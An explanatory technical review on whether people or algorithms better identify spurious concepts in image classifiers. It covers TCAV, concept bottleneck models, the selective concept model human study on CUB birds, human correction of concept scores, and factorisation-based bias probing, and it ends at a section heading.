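# Do people or models find spurious concepts better? The evidence from concept-based explanations of classifiers

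## Spurious concepts and the ways to look for them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. It learns from correctly labeled pictures and picks up whatever in them helps predict the label, including things that have nothing to do with the class. Concept-based explanations describe what a classifier relies on in terms that people can name, such as "striped" or "grass in the background". Either a person or another program can use these explanations to find things the classifier should not rely on.

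In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) trained a classifier to tell apart beaches, buses, airplanes, keyboards and birds. Every training picture of a keyboard also had a cat in it, but the test pictures of keyboards had none. A classifier trained on such pictures can learn to answer "keyboard" whenever there is a cat, which works throughout training but doesn't help it recognize a keyboard without a cat.

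A concept is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "cat" or "rows of keys". A spurious concept correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision, so a classifier that relies on it fails under distribution shift, when the data it is later used on differ from the training data. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) gives the everyday example of a model that learned to recognize dogs mostly from indoor photographs and whose users then send in outdoor ones.

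The training pictures alone cannot settle what counts as "no proper ground". Every keyboard picture contains both the cat and the keys, so a program that measures only how well each concept predicts the label cannot tell which one is spurious. Somebody has to supply knowledge of what a keyboard is. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) define a concept as spurious if it is not a physical attribute of the object and goes with the label only because of a bias in the dataset. They allow exceptions, since an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that will remain reliable in practice.

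Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a spurious attribute when few pictures break the link between that attribute and the label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The paper's Waterbirds dataset has two labels (waterbird, landbird) and two backgrounds (water, land), which makes four groups. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on pictures mixed in those proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would get every waterbird on land wrong.

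The keyboard case is more severe because no training picture shows a keyboard without a cat. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure the damage there by the model's accuracy on test pictures of the affected class.

### Concept vectors

A neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers at each of its layers. These numbers are the activations, and a list of *m* of them is a point in a space of *m* dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for one concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, fit one as follows:

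1. Collect pictures that show the concept and random pictures for contrast. For some concepts they used about 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points, which gives a flat boundary between them.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary (its normal vector), pointing to the side where the concept is.

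Yuksekgonul and colleagues do the same with 50 pairs of pictures for each concept. Their linear classifier is a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. To score a new picture *x* for the concept, they project its activations f(x) onto the concept vector c:

score(x) = (f(x) · c) / (c · c)

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

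For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Two pictures with cats have activations (4, 2) and (3, 4), and two without cats have (2, 1) and (1, 3). The boundary with the widest margin is the line 2a₁ + a₂ = 7.5, and its normal vector is c = (2, 1). A picture's score is 2a₁ + a₂ divided by c · c = 5. Both cat pictures score 10/5 = 2, both others score 5/5 = 1, and the boundary is at 1.5. A new picture at (5, 1) scores (10 + 1)/5 = 2.2, well on the cat side, and one at (1, 1) scores 3/5 = 0.6, on the other side.

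A high score means that the concept is present in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses it. To test that, Kim and colleagues move the activations a small step along the concept vector and check whether the output for the class rises. If the network in the example computed its "keyboard" output as 3a₁ − a₂, a step of (2, 1) in the cat direction would raise that output by 6 − 1 = 5. Their TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's pictures for which the output rises.

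TCAV will produce a concept vector from any two sets of pictures, even random ones. Kim and colleagues guard against this by refitting the vector many times, typically 500, and keeping a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. The example pictures can also be biased. If all the cats in the example set lie on sofas, the "cat" vector will point partly towards sofas, and a search for spurious concepts that uses this vector will partly measure the model's sensitivity to sofas.

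A concept can be defined by text alone, without example pictures. CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and their descriptions in one shared space, can turn the word "stripes" directly into a vector, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues use it to define concepts this way. In concept discovery, a program extracts vectors from the network without a predefined list of concepts, and someone then has to work out what each vector stands for.

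### Concept bottlenecks and pruning

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a set of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as f(g(x)), where g maps the image to concept scores and f maps the scores to a prediction. One of their models grades arthritis in knee x-rays from concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that score and see how this affects the grade. However, the training data need a label for every concept as well as for the final answer.

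The post-hoc variant, which is applied to a classifier after training, avoids that drawback. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take a trained network, fit concept vectors to it (using a different dataset if necessary), project each picture onto them, and train a simple linear model on the resulting scores. A penalty during this training pushes many of the weights to zero, which keeps the list of concepts for each class short enough to read. However, Koh and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods can fail when the original network never learned the concept in question.

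Because the last stage is linear, each concept has one weight per class that a person can edit. Pruning sets a concept's weight to zero, which removes its effect on the prediction. Suppose the class "keyboard" has a weight of 1.0 on "keys" and 1.5 on "cat". Pruning "cat" leaves a total of 1.0, which puts "keyboard" at a disadvantage against classes whose weights are intact. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore have a second version that scales the remaining weights back up to the old total, here 2.5 on "keys".

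Pruning removes only the influence that passes through that one weight. If "whiskers" and "fur" are also on the list, the cat can still affect the prediction through them. A hybrid model in the same paper adds a second predictor that works directly from the activations to make up for concepts missing from the list. The cat can affect the prediction through that predictor too, where its influence isn't shown as a named concept.

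To judge how good an edit is, experimenters often compare it with an oracle, a method that uses information nobody would have in practice. One oracle retrains the model on pictures from the test conditions. Another repeatedly prunes the concept whose removal most improves accuracy under those conditions. An oracle's result indicates roughly how much improvement was available, but a person or program can't fairly be expected to beat it.

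### Five steps in the search for a bias

Removing a trained classifier's dependence on cats takes five steps, and a person or a program can do any of them.

1. Proposing concepts. An expert can write the list. A program can take it from a database of everyday knowledge (a keyboard has keys, a cat has whiskers) or extract it from the network by concept discovery.
2. Ranking them. Lists can run to hundreds of concepts, so the ones worth checking have to come first. A person can go by experience, and a program can sort by weight.
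3. Recognising a bias in what is shown. Given example pictures, concept scores or some other display, the viewer has to notice that the classifier's answers depend on, say, colour. A program that controls the pictures can change the colour, leave everything else alone and record what the classifier does.
4. Judging which concepts are spurious. Given that the classifier uses "cat" for keyboards, somebody has to decide that it should not. People can tick concepts on a list, and Enouen and Galhotra also put the question to a language model.
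5. Removing them. This can be as simple as pruning, by hand or automatically, or it can involve retraining the classifier.

Recognising a bias, which means finding out whether something like the background affects the classifier's answer, is easy to confuse with judging whether that concept should matter for the task. A birdwatcher may know that water is not part of a gull and still look through fifty pictures of gulls without noticing that the classifier is confident only about the ones at sea.

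The question of whether people or programs are better therefore has a separate answer at each step. A person might immediately pick "cat" out of a list but never have thought to put it there. Mistakes also carry forward, since nobody can reject a concept that was never proposed. Success at one step can also look like failure at another. "Cat" is among the most informative concepts in the keyboard training data, so a program that selects concepts for how well they predict the label is working correctly when it selects "cat".

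### The test data

Five datasets recur in the experiments, and they differ in whether there is a known bias to find.

CUB has no spurious concepts built in. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and had online workers mark 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. The attributes describe the bird but not its surroundings, so someone choosing among them has no background concept to reject. Koh and colleagues keep 112 of the attributes and give every bird of a species the same values by majority vote. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, group those 112 into 28 broader concepts such as "wing colour". Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the pictures also occur in ImageNet, a large collection that many networks train on first, so a network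 may already have trained on some of its test pictures.

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, had a professional labelling company mark 40 attributes on each face. Barker and colleagues use these attributes as concepts for identifying people. Sagawa and colleagues use the same photographs to study bias in a classifier that distinguishes blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of their 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

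MetaShift, the source of the keyboard case, consists of 12,868 sets of ordinary photographs from 410 classes. Liang and Zou sorted the photographs by what else is in the picture, for example "cat with sink" or "cat with fence". An experimenter can therefore train a model on one context, test it on another, and know what changed. Enouen and Galhotra use a smaller version in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

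To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The training set has 4,795 pictures, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents a program that draws two abstract animals, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has its legs moved outwards. The experimenter can tie colour, block shape, posture or background to either animal. Real photographs do not allow that much control, and people bring prior ideas to them that they do not have about Peeky or Stretchy. In an earlier study of horse pictures, for example, some participants began to reason about riding equipment. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt,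 Schuessler and colleagues (2022) let the animals' leg positions overlap slightly, so that some pictures are impossible to classify by the legs. In those pictures Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, which gives the classifier a reason to use colour.

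## People and an algorithm compared at choosing informative concepts

The claim that models choose better concepts than people comes from an experiment on the CUB bird dataset, in which nobody had planted a bias. Barker and colleagues wanted to shorten the list of concepts that a person has to read, because people can reason about only a few concepts at once and concept bottleneck models often use dozens. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) cites a post-hoc bottleneck that used about 50 concepts for each of its ten classes.

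Barker and colleagues propose the selective concept model (SCOM), which can predict from any subset of the concepts. An algorithm selects a subset for each picture, and the user can change it without retraining the model. For example, they suggest that a user could forbid the model from using a sensitive concept, such as a person's sex.

### Predicting from any subset

Like an ordinary bottleneck, a SCOM starts with a network that turns the picture into a list of concept scores c. For the birds, Barker and colleagues reused the scores from one of Koh and colleagues' models, which gets 96.6% of the concepts right. An output network must then predict the species from the scores, even when some are missing.

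The simplest way to leave out a concept is to set its score to zero. However, zero can also be a real score, meaning that the bird lacks the property, and the network cannot tell the two cases apart. Barker and colleagues therefore attach a mask m, a list with a 1 for every concept in use and a 0 for every concept left out. The output network receives the masked scores followed by the mask itself:

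c̃ = [c ⊙ m, m]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Suppose there are three concepts with scores (0.9, 0.8, 0) and the user drops the second. The mask is (1, 0, 1), and the network receives (0.9, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The second and third scores are now both zero, but the mask shows that only the third zero is the concept's actual score.

During training, each batch of pictures gets a new random mask. The program draws a number k from one to the total number of concepts, each equally likely, and then picks k concepts at random. The network therefore trains equally often on small and large sets.

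### Choosing the subset by mutual information

The algorithm should pick the k concepts that together reveal most about the label. Mutual information measures this in bits:

I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about it before anything is known. It is 1 bit for two equally likely classes and about 7.6 bits for 200 equally common species. H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the concepts in C are known. The formula scores a whole set because concepts overlap. Belly colour and wing colour may each narrow down the species considerably, but if they usually match, knowing the second adds little.

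There are 376,740 ways to choose 6 concepts out of 28, which is too many to try for every picture. Barker and colleagues use a greedy shortcut called backward elimination:

1. Start with all 28 concepts.
2. Leave out each remaining concept in turn and run the output network on the rest.
3. Drop the concept whose absence costs the least information.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k concepts remain.

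Reducing 28 concepts to 6 takes 28 + 27 + … + 7 = 385 runs. The researchers also tried forward selection, which starts with an empty set and adds the most useful concept at each step.

Mutual information is hard to estimate when the scores are continuous, so the algorithm minimises the entropy of the network's output instead:

H(Ŷ | C) = −Σ p(ŷ | c) log p(ŷ | c)

The sum runs over the species, and p(ŷ | c) is the probability that the network assigns to each one. The output entropy is low when one species has nearly all the probability. Barker and colleagues prove that minimising it selects the same concepts as maximising I(Y; C) if the network's probabilities are the true ones. H(Y) does not depend on which concepts the algorithm picks, so maximising I(Y; C) means minimising H(Y | C), which equals the output entropy under that condition.

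Barker and colleagues point out that the network must be well trained for this to hold. Output entropy measures how certain the network is, so it is also low when the network is certain of the wrong species. The proof is also about an average over pictures, while the algorithm picks concepts for one picture at a time.

On the bird data, the network was about as accurate with the 6 concepts that backward elimination selected as with all 28. Barker and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.3% with all 28 concepts. With 6, they report 76.1% in their text and 75.5%, plus or minus 1 point, in their results table. The table below gives the accuracy of the same output network with concepts from four sources, including the human participants described in the next part.

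| Concepts used | Backward elimination | Forward selection | Random choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 16.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 46.4% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 62.6% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 53.0% |
| 28 (all) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | – |

The algorithm also worked on CelebA, where the task was to tell 20 celebrities apart. With 5 of the 40 concepts, backward elimination reached 60.8%, compared with 45.8% for an older selection method called L2X and 22.0% for random choice. Using all 40 concepts gave 63.8%. No people chose concepts for this dataset.

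### The human experiment

Barker and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Participants earned $8 an hour, or up to $9 with a bonus for careful work. Each participant saw 30 bird pictures from the CUB test set, with 28 checkboxes next to each picture. They were asked to tick every concept that was relevant for predicting the species from that image, with no limit on the number. Barker and colleagues released the resulting 900 selections as a dataset called CUB-Sel.

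When several people saw the same picture, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. Two people who each ticked six boxes at random would differ on about 9.4, counting every concept that only one of them ticked. If the participants' lists were about that long, they agreed about as much as chance would predict. The number of concepts ticked also varied a lot between people and between pictures.

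Barker and colleagues then gave the selected concepts to the output network and measured how often it predicted the right species, which they call the "human accuracy". At every set size, this accuracy was lower than with randomly chosen concepts. Participants often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which the algorithm rarely selected. They seldom ticked "nape colour" or "under tail colour", and some said they struggled to understand these terms.

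### Why people's choices scored so low

Participants chose concepts but did not classify the birds themselves. Barker and colleagues state that "human accuracy" measures how informative those concepts are for the model, and that the result might differ if people made the classifications. A participant could choose the features they would use to recognise a gull and still score badly, because the network relies on other features.

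The algorithm also had a large advantage because it could run the output network hundreds of times on each picture and keep the terms that made the network's prediction most certain. The participants had only a photograph and a list of terms, and they never saw the network's scores or learned how well their earlier choices had worked. The experiment therefore compares a procedure tuned to one network with people who knew nothing about that network.

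The people were also answering a different question from the algorithm. Someone who ticks belly colour, breast colour and underparts colour because all three are relevant has answered reasonably, but if a network can use only a few concepts, two of these may add almost nothing to the third. The number of possible values also limits how much information a concept can carry. One with three values, such as short, medium and long, can supply at most about 1.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

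The participants' below-random scores are less damning because forward selection also scored below random choice. With 12 concepts, it reached 65.7%, against 71.3% for random concepts, even though it used the network's own output to choose. The human figures may also rest on little data at some sizes, because participants decided how many concepts to select and each figure presumably comes only from selections of that size. The accuracy of exactly 0.0% with one concept suggests that few selections contained only one.

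The CUB labels are another difficulty. According to *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024), the online workers who made the original annotations were not bird experts, and Koh and colleagues kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the majority vote.

Because that vote gave every bird of a species the same labels, a picture can be labelled with a feature that isn't visible in it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird photographed from behind whose label still includes a striped breast. A participant has good reason to leave "breast pattern" unticked for that picture. The network that scores the concepts learned to predict a breast pattern anyway, which it has to do from some other part of the picture.

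*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that this happens. With labels assigned by species, the scores for other body parts use the bird's head as a proxy. Researchers call such effects leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where a predicted concept has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does:

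I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of the concept and Ĉ is the model's score for it. A score named "under tail colour" might be useful to the output network partly because it contains information about the head. The algorithm can use that information, but a person who judges a concept by its name can't know about it. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between people and the algorithm comes from this leakage.

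Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not necessarily experts and that experts might have chosen differently. An experienced birdwatcher, for example, would know what "nape" means.

The experiment gives no evidence on whether people or the algorithm are better at finding biases. Nobody asked the participants to look for a bias, and the CUB concepts include no background features that they could have rejected. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the results could not show whether one choice of concepts would hold up better than another under changed conditions.

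A later comparison on the same birds had a different outcome. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) tested whether a program given all 312 CUB attributes would choose the 112 that most researchers use, which they call the manual selection. The program chose the same 112, and with only 80 concepts its accuracy was within 0.6% of the manual selection's.

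However, Koh and colleagues made this "manual" selection with a voting and counting rule, so it involved little human judgement about individual concepts. Raman and colleagues found that ranking the attributes by variance also recovers the 112. An attribute that occurs in very few species has low variance, so both rules discard it. Because both rules are statistical, their agreement is little evidence of how well people choose concepts.

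### When the most informative concept is the bias

A concept scores higher on mutual information the better it predicts the label in the training data, and a spurious concept predicts it by definition. For example, suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, with equally many pictures of each. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels do not, the presence of grass predicts the label.

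| | Grass | Visible horns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cow pictures with it | 95% | 70% |
| Share of camel pictures with it | 5% | 10% |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.71 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Accuracy on pictures like the training data | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy once grass is independent of the animal | 50% | 80% |

Before we know anything about a picture, our uncertainty about which of the two answers is right is 1 bit. Knowing whether the picture contains grass makes one answer 95% likely, which leaves −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Knowing this therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.71 bits.

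Horns are visible in 40% of the pictures, and 87.5% of those show cows, which leaves 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the animal. In the other 60%, three quarters of the animals are camels, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average is 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.70 bits, so knowing whether horns are visible reduces the original 1 bit of uncertainty by only 0.30 bits.

An algorithm allowed to keep only one concept will choose grass. It will do so even if it chooses separately for each picture, because grass leaves 0.29 bits of entropy whether it is present or absent, and horns never leave less than 0.54. For a cow on sand, the algorithm keeps "no grass" because the entropy is low, but it is low because the network is 95% certain of a wrong answer, that the animal is a camel.

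If new pictures show both animals on grass equally often, a classifier that uses grass is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. One that uses horns is still right 80% of the time, since (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80%.

Allowing a second concept does not fix the problem. If horns and grass are independent within each class, the classifier still predicts "cow" whenever there is grass and "camel" whenever there is none. For a cow with horns on sand, the horns multiply the odds of "cow" by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, but the missing grass divides them by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the classifier predicts "camel". For a camel without horns on grass, the grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 19 and the missing horns divide them by only 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the classifier predicts "cow".

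A person who knows that cows also live in dry places might tick only "horns". Barker and colleagues score choices on pictures like the training data, where this person would get 80% and the algorithm 95%. After the change in backgrounds, the person would still get 80%, but the algorithm would drop to 50%.

Researchers still select concepts by this rule. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts before training by their mutual information with the label, minus a penalty for information they share with concepts already selected. The penalty is meant to remove near-duplicates such as "red breast" and "red chest". In the cow example, though, it would also penalize horns, the valid concept. Horns and grass share 0.23 bits because both occur with cows, so once grass is selected, the score for horns falls from 0.30 to 0.06 bits.

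A SCOM makes it easy to act on a bias that somebody has already noticed. The user masks out "grass", and the output network can use "horns" instead because it has trained on sets without "grass". Barker and colleagues warn that masking removes only the explicit dependence on the concept. Correlated concepts may still carry its influence, as "whiskers" and "fur" could for the cat, and the masked concept also affected the network's parameters during training.

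### Copying a teacher's shortcuts

An algorithm can also choose concepts to match another classifier instead of the label. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, do this in order to build small bottlenecks without human annotations. They begin with an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and a large pool of unnamed patterns that a program has extracted from the network's activations. The concepts come from this pool, one at a time:

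1. Predict the teacher's outputs as well as possible from the concepts selected so far. The part that remains unexplained is the residual R.
2. Take the pictures with the largest residuals and find the regions that the teacher uses but the current bottleneck does not.
3. Collect the patterns that are most active in those regions.
4. Add the pattern j whose activations c_j best match the residual, as measured by ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖.

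The process stops when the bottleneck is close enough to the teacher or no longer improves. Across six image datasets, it selected 145 concepts on average, and its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. When concepts were selected at random instead, it used 231 concepts and its accuracy was 2.1 points below the teacher's.

Stammer and colleagues list as a limitation that the bottleneck reproduces any shortcut the teacher relies on. This happens because the procedure selects concepts that reduce disagreement with the teacher. For example, if the teacher tells cows from camels by grass alone, adding "grass" to the bottleneck brings the residual to zero, and the procedure stops without adding "horns". In that case, an accuracy close to the teacher's indicates that the bottleneck has copied the shortcut.

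Stammer and colleagues expect that a short list of concepts will help people notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut, since a person can review a few dozen named concepts but not thousands. They also note that the classifier may rely on a correctly named concept for the wrong reason. Both points are plausible, but the paper did not test either with human reviewers or plant a shortcut in any of its datasets. Other software ranks concepts by how suspicious they are, which is a different task from finding the most informative ones.

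### How a later paper repeats the finding

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) write that the concepts people identified in Barker and colleagues' experiment varied widely. They also write that when a concept model used those concepts, it did worse on downstream tasks (whatever the classifier finally has to predict) than when it used the concepts the model identified.

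The summary is broadly accurate and mentions that a model used the concepts, but it leaves out that the algorithm relied on the model's certainty to choose them. It also refers to "tasks", although Barker and colleagues tested people's choices on only one task, naming bird species.

In their review of earlier human studies, Furby and colleagues place this one under human concept preference. They place the experiment where people pruned concepts after a distribution shift, and did better than random pruning, under bias discovery. Someone who quotes only the sentence about preference could easily conclude that people are bad at finding spurious concepts, although the review also reports evidence in their favour.

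Later in their paper, Furby and colleagues cite the finding more broadly, as showing that concept bottleneck models may not give concepts the same weight as people would. They regard their own results as consistent with this. But Barker and colleagues recorded which boxes people ticked, which does not show how much weight a person would give each concept.

### When people correct the concepts

Furby and colleagues' own two studies are about people correcting a model's concept scores. The person sees the model's prediction and concept scores, can change a score with a slider, and immediately sees whether the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues had shown that accuracy rises when a program replaces wrong scores with the true values, and Furby and colleagues wanted to know whether it also rises when people make the changes.

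In the expert study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed 10 pictures as melanoma or as seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of these pictures. Seven participants made 93 changes to the concept scores, but only 14 altered the model's prediction. These seven diagnosed 78.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for the other five. The study had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit.

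In the other study, 104 laypeople, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each, 14 of them with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. One version of the model chose the recommended move for 98.9% of test examples, while the other, which was trained on a different design of aces and sevens, did so for only 81.3%. Of the 52 players who could change concept scores, 23 made a total of 243 changes. They did not play significantly better than the players who left the scores alone.

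In the expert study and with the weaker blackjack model, people's changes made the concept scores more accurate or left them about as accurate as before. The models' final predictions improved or held steady with the weaker blackjack model, but tended to get worse in the expert study and with the stronger blackjack model. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts.

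Other explanations are possible. In the blackjack study, 160 of the 243 changes were classified as the kind people make when they are unsure or want to see how the model reacts. The stronger blackjack model already had 99.8% of its concepts right, so there was almost nothing to correct.

Correcting a concept's score can also make a prediction worse if the concept is spurious. Suppose the cow classifier misses the grass under a camel and therefore answers "camel". If a person corrects the score for grass, the answer changes to "cow", because the correction doesn't change how much weight the classifier gives to grass. Furby and colleagues did not check whether any of their concepts were spurious, so this is only a possibility.

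Bogani and colleagues criticise the design of both studies. The blackjack study had only 13 people in each condition, and its sliders allowed intermediate values for concepts that are either present or absent. Neither study had a group that worked without help from the model, and the expert study also lacked a group that saw only the predicted diagnosis.

Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart with the help of a model that used six concepts and was right on 80% of the pictures. The researchers chose pictures in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoids the problem of the bird seen from behind. People's accuracy was 73% without help, 79% with the predicted species alone, 82% with the concepts shown as well, and 83% when they could also change the concepts. Only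 the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no help.

Participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. They were correct in 88% of the trials where they changed something, compared with 79% of the other trials. Motivation may explain part of this difference, since about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did.

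In the other study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure". They again changed wrong concepts more often than right ones (22% against 9%), but accuracy was about the same with and without changes (82% and 83%). Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections help when people find the task difficult and can easily see whether a concept is present. Their sparrow result makes it harder to read Furby and colleagues' findings as evidence of a general mismatch between the concepts people and models use.

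## How software extracts concepts and ranks the suspicious ones

A person correcting a model's concept scores can only correct concepts already on the list. Software can extract that list from the network itself, then rank the concepts by how likely each one is to be a bias instead of by how well it predicts the label. The researchers who built such software did not have people attempt the same search, so their results show how well software does but not whether people would do better.

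### Factorising activations

Non-negative matrix factorisation extracts concepts from patches, small squares that a program cuts out of many pictures. The network turns each patch into a list of activations, and stacking these lists gives a table A with one row per patch. The program then searches for a few concept vectors whose weighted sums come as close as possible to every row:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U holds the weights for one patch. No number in U, W or the activations may be negative, so researchers take the activations from a layer that replaces negative values with zero.

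For example, suppose a layer has three activations and the program may use two concept vectors. It finds w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 3, 1).

| Patch | Activations | Weight on w₁ | Weight on w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little water | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Open water | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Webbed foot on grass | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Webbed feet in water | (2, 6, 3) | 1 | 2 |

The last row is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 6, 3). Real activations rarely fit this well. A patch with activations (3, 3, 2) has no exact solution, and the closest fit has weights of about 1.4 and 0.96, which give about (2.8, 2.9, 2.4). Working out that w₁ stands for water is a later step, based on the patches where w₁ is largest.

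To find the vectors, the program starts with a guess for W and computes the best non-negative weights U. It then holds U fixed, improves W, and repeats the two steps. The error never rises from one round to the next, but the process can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

Because the weights cannot be negative, concepts never cancel each other out. A method that allowed negative weights might describe a patch as "a lot of water minus some sand", which is hard to picture. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, report that the developers of an earlier method, ICE, found factorised concepts more interpretable than those from clustering or principal component analysis.

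### Sparse autoencoders and concepts defined by text

A factorisation typically yields around ten concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder yields thousands for a whole collection of pictures. It is a small network that converts a list of activations z into a much longer list of concept activations f(z), nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs z from that list:

f(z) = ReLU(W_encᵀ z)

ẑ = W_decᵀ f(z)

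ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖z − ẑ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the concept activations, which pushes most of them to zero. After training, each row of W_dec is a concept vector.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with three older methods, including a relative of non-negative factorisation, on photographs with every object labelled. The sparse autoencoder's concepts matched the labelled objects better on almost every measure.

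A third approach, used in *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025), starts with about 160,000 phrases from picture captions. The caption "a bird flying over a water tank", for example, yields "bird", "water", "tank" and "water tank". CLIP turns each phrase into a vector. These concepts have names from the start, but they are limited to things that people mention in captions and that CLIP can represent.

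### Probing the classifier's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) rank factorised concepts by examining what would correct a classifier's mistakes. Their method requires the trained classifier, which it leaves unchanged, and an audit set of additional pictures with correct class labels. These pictures don't need labels for backgrounds or other possible biases.

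Their reasoning is that a waterbird on land still has the features of a waterbird. If the classifier takes it for a landbird, the missing evidence is probably the water. If the classifier takes a landbird for a waterbird, water in the picture is the likely reason. Correcting the first mistake should add water to the activations, and correcting the second should remove it. For a class y, the procedure is as follows:

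1. Take the audit pictures that the classifier assigns to y, cut them into patches and factorise the activations.
2. Collect the false negatives (pictures of y that the classifier assigned to another class) and the false positives (pictures of another class that it assigned to y).
3. For each mistake, fit non-negative concept weights to the picture's activations a. Concept k counts as present if its weight is above zero. Write Iₖ(a) = 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.
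4. Move the activations one step towards the right answer: a′ = a − d∇L(a). The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and its gradient ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest. The number d sets the size of the step. Replace any negative activations with zero.
5. Fit the weights again and record which concepts have appeared or disappeared.

Training uses gradients to change a network's weights, but here only the activations of one picture move. The score of concept k combines two averages:

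E_FN = average of Iₖ(a′) − Iₖ(a) over the false negatives

E_FP = average of Iₖ(a) − Iₖ(a′) over the false positives

Sₖ = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

A concept that always appears in false negatives and always disappears from false positives scores 1.

If a step towards "waterbird" adds (2, 0, 1), the table's concept vector for water, the classifier relies on water alone. A duck in a field has activations (0, 3, 1), with weights of 0 on water and 1 on webbed feet. The step moves it to (2, 3, 2), where both weights are 1, so water has appeared. A sparrow by a pond has activations (2, 0, 1), and the step away from "waterbird" moves it to (0, 0, 0), so water has disappeared. If water appears in 8 of 10 false negatives like the duck and disappears from 6 of 10 false positives like the sparrow, it scores (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Webbed feet score 0 because neither step changes their weight.

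### How well the probe detects known biases

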